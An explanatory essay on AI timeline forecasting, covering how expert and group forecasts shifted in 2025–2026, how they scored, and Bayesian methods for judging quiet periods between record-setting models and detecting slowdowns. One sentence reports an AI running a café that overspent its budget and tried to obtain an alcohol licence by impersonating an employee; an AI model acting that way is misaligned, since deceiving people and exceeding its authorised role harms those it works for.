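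| January 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model and moved its dates later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group wrote that better modelling had changed its views more than the year's events had. In particular, it now expected AI to speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the result, although his intuition was that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away.

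Newspapers reported the change as a retreat, and *The Guardian* wrote in a headline that a leading expert had delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these articles contained substantial errors.

Three months later both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this partly to new models keeping to the faster trend and to METR's new set of tasks showing faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought a model would need to replace a company's programmers, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. With time horizons doubling every four months, as he now estimated, that change brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third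 of his revision.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They calculated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. METR had estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the same number. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, with Kokotajlo's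 settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The group checked the new date against simple extrapolations of research skill, staff productivity and the share of work that Anthropic had automated, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. It also kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

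The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that the 80% was only a guess. METR's estimate for all developers was only 1.4, and AI's contribution would be about 1.3 on the same assumption. That would have been much less surprising under the group's model.

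The new forecast may also be hard to score. Since August the authors have assumed that AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it in 2027, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts scored

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025:

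| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 41% |
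| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. Some had expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. The revenue forecast was low partly because it started from an old figure. The companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, but even a forecaster who knew that and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

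Half of the survey's respondents expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were not a typical group. Those who gave earlier dates did no better on the survey than those who gave later ones. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this to between 70% and 90%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, while AI's effect on the speed of research was at only 17% of the predicted level. By November, on METR's figures, that effect was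 five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal in nine months suggests that nobody had measured the effect well in February, and perhaps not in November either.

The broadest comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions). He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model scored 53% a year before that.

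Todd was more bullish than most of the panel. Most members expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

The FrontierMath miss is especially striking because Todd predicted a lower number than the people in Epoch AI's survey, who had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. He made his forecast months after theirs, and for a date a year further off. He says he missed because he assumed that progress would fall partway back towards its pace before 2024, and because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

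The S-shaped curve behind the ECI shows how much the second mistake can matter. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% in about a year. Extending a straight line through those percentages gives a forecast of only 68% for September 2026, when the actual score was 94%. Converting the scores into margins and continuing at the same rate gives about 89%. The starting score is uncertain, but starting from 3% would still give about 86%.

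Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. This ranking covers only about 18 months of fast progress, so it favors people who always forecast fast progress and would have scored badly if AI had slowed down.

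In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why Ryan Greenblatt doubted this forecast.

### Mathematics in 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

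In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. The survey's median forecast was about 28 years too late.

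Surveys of this kind are not very reliable. In a 2023 survey, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the question's definition, as AI Futures Project notes. Many respondents had probably never thought hard about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. But people who followed AI closely did not foresee it either. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

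The advance was hard to predict even two months beforehand. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. On July 3 Wiblin called this impressive but said the renaissance in AI mathematics he once expected had not arrived, "at least not yet". He wondered whether few people were trying, and noted that OpenAI had not said how much computation the result took. Both points were good reasons not to conclude much from the lack of other results.

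Models progressed quickly from solving problems with known answers to making discoveries that need new ideas, though Todd had expected a wider gap between the two. FrontierMath was a better guide to this progress than his intuition. Benchmarks may be less informative about other work. An AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months, and once tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating an employee. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

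### Which updates were mistakes

Most of the dates forecasters argued about are still in the future, so it is too early to say who was right. But one can judge whether they had good reasons to change their forecasts when they did.

Greenblatt had thought a large jump in AI progress was possible by August 2025. When it did not come, he lowered his probability for the earliest dates. Keeping his January figures would have meant ignoring that result. Progress then sped up, which was mostly bad luck for his forecast, though he could perhaps have given more weight to his own finding that time horizons were growing faster than before.

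Todd made a different error by expecting progress to return to an old trend. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the pace of progress had roughly doubled in April 2024. A forecaster who chose a rate halfway between the old and new ones would have expected about three-quarters of the progress that the new rate implied. That was a sensible hedge in early 2025, when the faster trend was less than a year old. It became harder to defend as the trend continued, and Todd says he had corrected it by the end of the year.

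The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December because it had found faults in its old model, which is a good reason to change a forecast at any time. But the main correction was to expect less help from AI in research, and the new model failed on that point in November. Either the project overcorrected or METR's estimate is too high.

The full move on Metaculus during 2025 is harder to justify. Some of the reasons for it were sound, especially the disappointing spread of reasoning skills. Another, at least for Wiblin, was a factual mistake. He believed models were becoming uneconomical because they had to think for so much longer, but Redwood Research later found that their cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a human's. Mood may explain the rest, since many people considered GPT-5 a failure although it was close to the existing trend. 80,000 Hours thought opinion had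 probably overshot when it calmed down in 2025, and was probably overshooting again when it turned in February 2026.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, made a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He thought the new dates were moving in the right direction, but that many people were only making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. That is a fair criticism of anyone who already believed the companies, but for everyone else METR's report was new evidence from a more independent source. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

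## How much a quiet week should change a forecast

Many forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 relied partly on intuition. They can use how often new leading models usually appear to calculate how much a stretch without one should change a forecast. One quiet week should change it very little, but the small changes add up.

### The chance of silence

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest model gives new leaders a constant hazard rate, written λ, so a new one is as likely to appear a week after the last as three months after it. The chance of no new leader in t weeks is then

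P(none in t weeks) = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. To see where this comes from, suppose the chance of a new leader on any given day is 1 in 49. The chance of a quiet day is then 48/49, and the chance of 28 quiet days in a row is 48/49 multiplied by itself 28 times, or about 56%. Cutting time into ever smaller pieces gives the formula.

Since early 2024 a new model has taken the lead on the ECI about every seven weeks, so λ is about 1/7 per week. Even if progress stays perfectly steady at that rate, the chance of no new leader is 56% over four weeks, 32% over eight weeks and 16% over thirteen weeks (a quarter of a year).

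### Comparing explanations

That 16% is the chance of silence if the pace is unchanged, not the chance that progress is continuing. To get from the first to the second, a forecaster needs a Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Silence is certain if progress has stopped and has a chance of e^(−λt) if the pace is unchanged, so the Bayes factor for "stopped" against "unchanged" is 1 divided by e^(−λt), or e^(λt).

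The forecaster then multiplies the odds by this factor. A 5% belief that progress has stopped means odds of 1 to 19. After eight quiet weeks the factor is 3.1, so the odds become 3.1 to 19, which is a probability of 14%.

| Quiet weeks | Chance if the pace is unchanged | Bayes factor for "stopped" | A 5% belief in a stop becomes | Bayes factor for "half the pace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 1.8 | 9% | 1.3 |
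| 8 | 32% | 3.1 | 14% | 1.8 |
| 13 | 16% | 6.4 | 25% | 2.5 |

A single quiet week has a factor of only 1.15 and moves the 5% to 5.7%. Thirteen in a row have a combined factor of 6.4, so a forecaster who ignores each one because the change is small will miss a much larger change.

The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. After thirteen quiet weeks, someone who began with a 1% belief that AI had stalled should be at 6%, and someone who began at 20% should be at 62%, even if they agree completely about how strongly quiet weeks suggest a stall.

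A quiet period is much weaker evidence that progress has slowed than that it has stopped. If new leaders now appear half as often, the factor is e^(λt/2), so it takes 26 quiet weeks to reach the same 6.4. If one of three equally productive companies has stopped, the rate falls by a third, and thirteen quiet weeks give a factor of only 1.9. Progress could also slow while new leaders kept arriving on time, if each improved less on the last. Forecasters would have to estimate the slope to detect that, because the count of new leaders would not change.

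### What the actual gaps show

Epoch AI published a list of record-setting models using data from September 1, 2026. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the 16 gaps between records averaged 52 days. Using that average instead of seven weeks barely changes the results. The 5% belief in a stop rises to 8%, 13% and 23% after four, eight and thirteen quiet weeks. The seven gaps since GPT-5 averaged 44 days, and with that average, thirteen quiet weeks would raise the belief to about 30%.

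The assumption of a constant hazard rate is a bigger problem. If the rate were constant, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about as large as their average, and half the gaps would be shorter than 36 days. The actual standard deviation is 25 days and the median is 48. New leaders appear more regularly than they would by chance, probably because a company that has just released a model needs time to prepare the next one.

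One can avoid the assumption by simply counting the gaps:

| Quiet weeks since the last new leader | Gaps that lasted longer | Bayes factor for "stopped" | A 5% belief in a stop becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 of 16 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 5 of 16 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 13 | 2 of 16 | 8.0 | 30% |

The first month of silence after a release therefore provides almost no evidence, while later months provide more than the simple formula implies. Nine of the 16 gaps lasted longer than six weeks, and only three of those lasted longer than ten. After six quiet weeks, four more therefore have a Bayes factor of 3, compared with 1.2 for the first four weeks after a release.

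The last row of the table depends on only two gaps, and all of these figures leave out GPT-4, which led for 352 days. With an average gap of 52 days, the simple formula puts the chance of a gap that long at about 1 in 900. A forecaster who relied on the formula and started out 5% sure that progress had stopped would have been 98% sure just before Claude 3 Opus came out.

The formula fails here because it allows only two explanations for a gap, a stop in progress and ordinary luck. A gap can also be long because the current leader is unusually strong. If one gap in 17 is like GPT-4's, a silence of several months has at least a 1 in 17 chance of occurring while progress continues, so the Bayes factor can't go above 17 until the silence has lasted about a year. Until then, a 5% belief in a stop can rise to at most 47%. The same allowance makes sense after any model that arrives with a large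 lead, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in November 2026.

In the summer of 2026, how much a forecast should have changed depended heavily on the choice of measure. In Epoch AI's September data, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 since June 9. Those 84 days without a new top score would raise a 5% belief that progress had stopped to 21% under the simple formula. But Epoch AI's other set of scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Fable 5, so on that measure the quiet period began on April 23 and had lasted 131 days, which would raise the belief to about 40%.

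The summer was hardly quiet by another index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. On September 1 it reported 66 for Claude Fable 5.1, the highest score it had measured. By those scores, the longest wait for a new high that summer was about six weeks. None of these indexes is clearly the right one, but a forecaster should pick one before a quiet period starts, because anyone who checks several afterwards and reports the quietest will find stalls too often.

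### Old news and withheld models

Companies hold models for weeks or months before release, so silence today is mainly evidence about earlier work. Suppose every model comes out nine weeks after the company finishes it. If all work had stopped thirteen weeks ago, finished models would still have come out for the first nine weeks, and only the last four would have been certain to be quiet. Thirteen quiet weeks are then only 1.8 times as likely if work stopped at that point as under steady progress. The full factor of 6.4 applies only if work stopped at least 22 weeks ago, and public silence of any length cannot show that work stopped last month.

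Companies may also have better models and not release them. A quiet period is certain in that case, as it is if progress has stopped, so the Bayes factor between the two explanations is exactly 1. Suppose a forecaster assigns 90% to an unchanged pace, 5% to a stop and 5% to every leading company withholding its best work. If an unchanged pace produces a new leader every seven weeks on average, thirteen quiet weeks change these probabilities to 58%, 21% and 21%. Both unusual explanations become about four times as likely, but the quiet weeks give no reason to prefer one to the other.

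Stopped work and withheld results mean very different things for a forecast. Say AI has a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 if work continues, publicly or not, and a 5% chance if work has stopped. Two forecasters both start with a 5% probability that work has stopped, so both give the milestone a 48% chance. After thirteen quiet weeks, the forecaster who allows for withholding lowers that to 41%, while the one who ignores withholding lowers it to 39%.

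To choose between the two explanations, forecasters need evidence that is likelier under one than the other. A result like the unreleased Claude model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much likelier if companies are holding back strong models than if they have none.

### Why the change cannot be zero

After so many qualifications, it may seem simplest to ignore quiet weeks and react only to releases. But that is inconsistent. A forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is:

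P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If a new leader this week would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the absence of one must lower it. Otherwise, the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, would not equal the current probability. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

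In a more complete example, a forecaster expects one new leader every seven weeks if the pace is unchanged. They give a 75% chance to that case, 20% to half the pace and 5% to new leaders no longer appearing. They think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 in the first case, 25% in the second and 5% in the third.

| Quiet weeks | Pace unchanged | Half the pace | Stopped | Chance of the milestone |
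|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 42.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | 6% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 40.4% |
| 8 | 59% | 28% | 12% | 37.4% |
| 13 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 32.8% |

One quiet week lowers the forecast from 42.8% by about half a point. A new leader during that week would raise it to 47.0%, a gain of about four points. The forecaster should expect an 89% chance of a quiet week and an 11% chance of a new leader, and the average of the two results, weighted by these probabilities, equals the original forecast.

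A forecaster who adds four points for every new leader but subtracts nothing during quiet weeks will become steadily more confident, even if new leaders appear exactly as often as expected. Lowering the forecast every quiet week and dismissing each new model as a minor update will make a forecaster steadily less confident.

Carlsmith (2023) describes a similar mistake in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. People who already expected AI to improve quickly, including Carlsmith himself, still became more worried when they tried a new model. He attributes this to future models seeming abstract until people can use them. He argues that if GPT-6 turns out about as good as someone expected, it should not change their mind much.

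He also explains that good forecasters can sometimes predict which way their forecasts will move next, a point that is commonly misunderstood. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You should be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. The expected change is still zero, because your confidence would rise by only one point if you are right and fall by 99 if you are wrong. Similarly, a forecaster can think that next week will probably make them slightly more pessimistic about AI progress and still have no reason to lower their forecast today.

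Carlsmith points out that forecasters should never see more than a 50% chance that their probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. In the simpler case with only two hypotheses, thirteen quiet weeks raise the probability of a stop fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The forecaster should expect a quiet period that long with a probability of about 20%, which is the limit for a fivefold rise. People who know they will be at 25% after any quiet summer should not be at 5% now, unless they think quiet summers are rare.

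Repeated swings in a forecast are suspicious too. A reader of the essay worked out that a forecast of 20% should have at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back, so ten such round trips in a row should have less than a half-percent chance. A forecaster who moves up and down that much with every release and quiet spell is probably reacting to mood.

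These rules apply to an ideal reasoner, and Carlsmith warns against taking them too literally. Few people have a full set of expectations about their own future opinions. If an earlier estimate was bad, he thinks it is better to say "oops" and correct it than to change it gradually for the sake of consistency.

### Searching a desk

New leaders appear repeatedly, so a forecaster can learn how often to expect them. But many AI forecasts concern an event that happens only once, such as the arrival of the first general AI system. How a quiet period should change those forecasts depends on what the forecaster believes about the timing.

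*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a case in which you are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in your desk, which has eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. You open them one by one and find nothing.

A student who took part in the research found an easy way to solve this. Imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two somewhere else. Each empty drawer removes one place in the desk, but the two places outside remain. After i empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i):

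| Empty drawers | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

If a desk has n drawers and the chance that it holds the letter starts at L, then after i empty drawers that chance is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that the letter is in the next drawer is L/(n − iL). Falk and colleagues call these hope functions. With each empty drawer, the first chance falls and the second rises.

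People find this hard. Of 61 American students, only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. In about two-thirds of their answers, they kept one of the probabilities fixed. Some insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty, and others subtracted ten points for each empty drawer. Forecasters could easily misread a quiet period in the same two ways, treating it as no evidence or as too much.

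The researchers then drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, to show people the two places the search would not cover. A third of a new group solved that version, and in a larger survey 56% of the answers were correct. But none of the same 163 people solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus. This suggests that a forecaster who understands the desk problem may still make the same mistake about AI releases.

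Releases resemble the desk because the gaps between them are fairly regular. If a forecaster uses the 16 recorded gaps and starts with a 5% chance that no new leader will ever come, the chance of another within four weeks is about 18% right after a new leader. After six quiet weeks, the chance of one in the next four weeks rises to 61%, although the chance that another will ever come falls from 95% to 91%. The forecaster can therefore reasonably be both more worried about a stop and more confident of a release soon.

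### Repeated attempts at a hard problem

Unlike a search through the drawers of a desk, research on general AI has no fixed number of attempts, and nobody knows how hard the problem is. A long run of failures should therefore make the next attempt look less promising, because it suggests that the problem is harder than people thought.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, worked out a rule for this. It treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If p is the chance one would have given the first trial, then after n failures the chance of success in the next one is

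1/(n + 1/p)

The rule works as if the forecaster had already seen 1/p imaginary trials, one of them a success. If p is 1/100, the forecaster starts with one success in 100 trials. After 100 real failures, the total is one success in 200 trials, so the estimated chance has halved.

The more firmly a forecaster held the original estimate, the more slowly the chance falls. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the same example with ten imaginary successes in 1,000 trials instead of one in 100. After 100 failures, the chance drops only from 1/100 to ten in 1,100, or 1/110.

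If p is one half, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2). The field began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without general AI. Laplace's rule then gave a 1/66 chance of general AI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success within one year and a 91% chance within ten. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1/300, based on how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. That gives a 4% chance by 2036.

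With these numbers, another year of failure only lowers the next year's chance of success from 1/364 to 1/365. Failure should change the forecast much more for someone who expected quick success. If you gave some advance a one-in-four chance of arriving in the next three months, four quarters without it should cut your chance for the following quarter to one in eight. A quiet period therefore counts most against the boldest forecasts, such as forecasts of the very fast progress that Greenblatt had thought possible in 2025.

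Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system as a trial, instead of each year. A year in which computation grows fourfold then contains about 139 trials, so a fruitless year of rapid growth is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than a fruitless year in the 1970s was. But many more trials are also coming soon, and this mattered more in his calculation. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% with years to 15% with computation. He settled on 8% after combining several versions of the model.

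These figures are much too low to use as a forecast in late 2026. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had come to the goal, and nearly all the important evidence since 2021 is of that kind. The rule is still useful for checking how much a failure should count when there is little else to go on.

The record of past leaders offers a rough check on the 5% belief that progress has stopped. In the ECI data to June 2026, a better model eventually overtook each of 17 leaders in a row, starting with GPT-4. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next leader would never be overtaken was 1/19, or about 5%. The rule starts by giving that outcome a 50% chance, which is implausibly high, so the 5% figure is more likely too high than too low, unless there is specific evidence of trouble such as a collapse in funding.

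### Questions with a deadline

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Each quiet week lowers the probability, both because it is evidence of a slower pace and because it leaves less time.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a new leader will appear within eight weeks. If new leaders appear every seven weeks on average, and there is a 5% chance that they have stopped appearing, the probability is 65%. After four quiet weeks, it is 40%. If the forecaster had kept the chance of a stop at 5%, the shorter time left would still have lowered the probability to 41%. The shorter time therefore accounts for nearly all of the 25-point fall, and new doubt about AI progress accounts for less than two points.

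The passage of time lowers a forecast less when the deadline is distant. If an event has a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of happening within four years, then after 13 weeks with no event and no new information, the chance that it happens by the original deadline is about 48%.

Not every deadline works like this. In the bus problem that Falk and colleagues used, it is 11:30 at night, and there is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one is sure to come by midnight. If no bus comes, the chance that they are running falls to 56% after five minutes, 43% after 15 and 20% after 25. It falls only because the wait makes it more doubtful that the buses are running. Someone who knew they were running would stay 100% sure of a bus by midnight, because it would have to arrive in the time left. A forecaster who knows that a company has promised a model by December is in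 a similar position, to the extent that the promise can be trusted.

The fall in Greenblatt's forecast for the start of 2029, from 25% to about 15%, can be split in the same way. When he made the change in August 2025, seven of the 48 months before the deadline had passed. With a constant hazard rate, that alone would have lowered his forecast to about 22%, and the remaining seven points would reflect what he learned during the year. But he thought success was much more likely in 2028 than in 2025, so the passage of time accounts for less than three points of the fall and the evidence for more than seven.

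With a constant hazard rate, the median date for an event moves one year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen. On that assumption, the passing of the year would account for 12 of the 28 months by which the Metaculus median slipped during 2025. But most forecasters already thought general AI was very unlikely to arrive in 2025, so its failure to arrive justified moving their median dates only a few weeks or months later.

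## Measuring whether progress has slowed

Counting new leaders does not show whether each one improves on the last by a smaller margin. To detect that kind of slowdown, a forecaster has to plot the leaders' scores against their release dates and estimate the slope.

### Fitting a line with one breakpoint

The usual method fits a line that can bend once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The score rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year afterwards. A computer tries many values of T, finds the best-fitting line for each, and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. The ratio (b + c)/b is the new pace divided by the old one, so a value of 2 means the pace has doubled and one half means it has halved.

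A trend line that is allowed to bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, so almost any noisy data will produce some bend. It is harder to tell how often chance alone would produce a bend as large as the one observed.

Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. In a typical run, they generated about 60 models a year, with capability rising steadily and then twice as fast, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Their method estimated capabilities from the scores, fit the bent line to the leading models, and reported a speed-up if the slope had risen enough. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

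The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when progress had sped up as when it had not. A forecaster who thought a speed-up had a 5% chance of having occurred would raise that to 12% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

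The simulations covered only speed-ups, so the method's error rates for slowdowns are unknown. A halving of the rate of progress should be harder to detect than a doubling, because it changes the slope by half as much. For example, if the initial rate is 15 points a year, doubling it adds 15 points a year, while halving it removes 7.5.

On real data, the method puts the breakpoint in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. The increase was a factor of 1.95, just short of the two they had set as the threshold for an alarm. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the breakpoint moved to mid-2024 and the factor fell to about 1.7. GPT-4 may explain part of the difference. It was ahead of the trend when it was released, so data that start shortly before then show little growth over the next year, which makes the later acceleration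 look larger.

Other measures also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% that October. The estimated ECI break comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, possibly because the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September, the best-fitting line may have had to steepen before they arrived.

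### Comparing eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend in AI capabilities, including a straight line, a line with a breakpoint, several accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted each one to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can closely follow noise in past data and still forecast poorly.

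The analysis covered the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Using separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

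WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, unlike in the work that companies have recently trained them for. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect. But the other three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and the WeirdML result is a warning that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

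The comparison is less useful for finding a slowdown, because only two of the eight curves, the ones made of separate straight segments, could have shown one. The other six could only keep the same pace or accelerate, and none had a ceiling.

Whether progress appears to have slowed also depends on the scale. The ECI rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, and *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months, going from 1.5 hours to 12 in a year. If the doubling time then lengthens to eight months, the horizon reaches about 34 hours a year later. Progress has slowed as measured by doubling time, but the horizon gained 22 hours in the second year, compared with 10.5 in the first. In the rest of this section, a slowdown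 means a lower slope on the ECI or a longer doubling time.

### How long a halved pace takes to show

Suppose the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, a new leader appears every seven weeks, and the leaders' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. That scatter is realistic, since the record-setting models in Epoch AI's table from April 2024 to November 2025 scatter by about 1.7 points around a straight line.

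Now the pace halves to 7.5 points a year. A forecaster who fits a new line to the models released since then will get a slope with a standard error of about

σ × √(12d / L³)

where σ is the scatter, d is the time between leaders in years, and L is the number of years since the slowdown began. The formula comes from dividing the scatter by the square root of two things multiplied together: the number of models, L/d, and the variance of their release dates, L²/12 if they are evenly spaced.

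| Months since the slowdown | Standard error of the new slope (points a year) | Size of the fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

After three months, the error in the estimated slope is larger than the original pace, so the estimate is useless. The estimate improves quickly after that, because later models add data points and extend the period they cover.

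A common standard is to wait until the fall, Δ, is two standard errors. Solving for the time gives

L = ∛(12d × (2σ/Δ)²)

With d = 7/52, σ = 2 and Δ = 7.5, L is 0.77 years, or about nine months. A fall of only a quarter would take about 15 months to detect. Ho and colleagues' method was much faster, partly because it was used to detect a doubling, which would take less than six months by this formula. It also used far more models and allowed many false alarms.

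Nine months is optimistic in some ways. The expected fall only reaches two standard errors by then, so about half of real slowdowns would take longer to reach that threshold. It takes nearly a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown.

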